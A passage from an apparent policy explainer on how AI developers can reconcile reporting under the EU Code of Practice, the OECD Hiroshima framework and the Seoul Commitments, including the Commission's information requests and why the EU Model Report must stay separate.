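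The Commission also used the requests to send companies guidance on how external evaluations should be done. Virkkunen said that judging today's models takes a high level of expertise and enough time. The guidance could matter more than the questions, because the EU Code leaves terms such as "adequate" and "state-of-the-art" partly open, and a company that has received the regulator's view of a proper evaluation will find it harder to defend a hurried one.

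Information requests are a preliminary step and don't imply that a company has broken the law. The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the summer's incidents insufficient, and the requests let it go beyond them. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts provide only for voluntary disclosure, so under those texts alone, a government that found the documents inadequate could only have asked again or looked for another law to use.

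### Could one report serve all three texts?

A developer that follows all three texts has to describe its risk management to three audiences, and much of the material is the same. The OECD designed its framework partly to avoid this duplication. The OECD says version 2.0 is aligned with other widely used risk management approaches and with voluntary commitments.

Neither the OECD nor the Commission appears to have published a table matching the OECD's questions to the measures of the EU Code. The OECD also warns that taking part in its reporting framework "does not constitute compliance with, or equivalence to, other frameworks", so a Hiroshima report sent to the AI Office would not automatically count towards compliance with the EU Code.

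It would be most practical for a company to start with the framework that the EU Code requires, since the Code has the most detailed list of contents. Publishing that framework with a few redactions would largely meet the Seoul promise. The company would also have to explain how outsiders take part in assessing risks and in checking whether it follows its framework (paragraph VIII), because the EU list covers only their role in the decision to proceed. It could then reuse this material for the OECD's questions on risk, security and governance, and write new answers on labelling and global challenges. Bogen and colleagues recommend copying such text into the OECD report instead of linking to it.

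A Hiroshima report, however, can't replace the EU Model Report. A typical Hiroshima report describes an organisation in general terms, whereas the Model Report has to justify the release of a particular model, with test results and random samples of its output. Parts of that evidence would be dangerous to publish, for example if they showed how to get useful help from the model with a pathogen. The Model Report therefore has to remain a separate document, even if the others fit together well.

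Companies may also have a reason to keep the reports separate. The AI Office can read whatever a company publishes for the OECD or under the Seoul Commitments, and can ask for the supporting documents. Virkkunen has said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, though she added that such statements could be part of the marketing. A company's lawyers might well conclude that its public reports should contain as little as possible that a regulator could cite against it.
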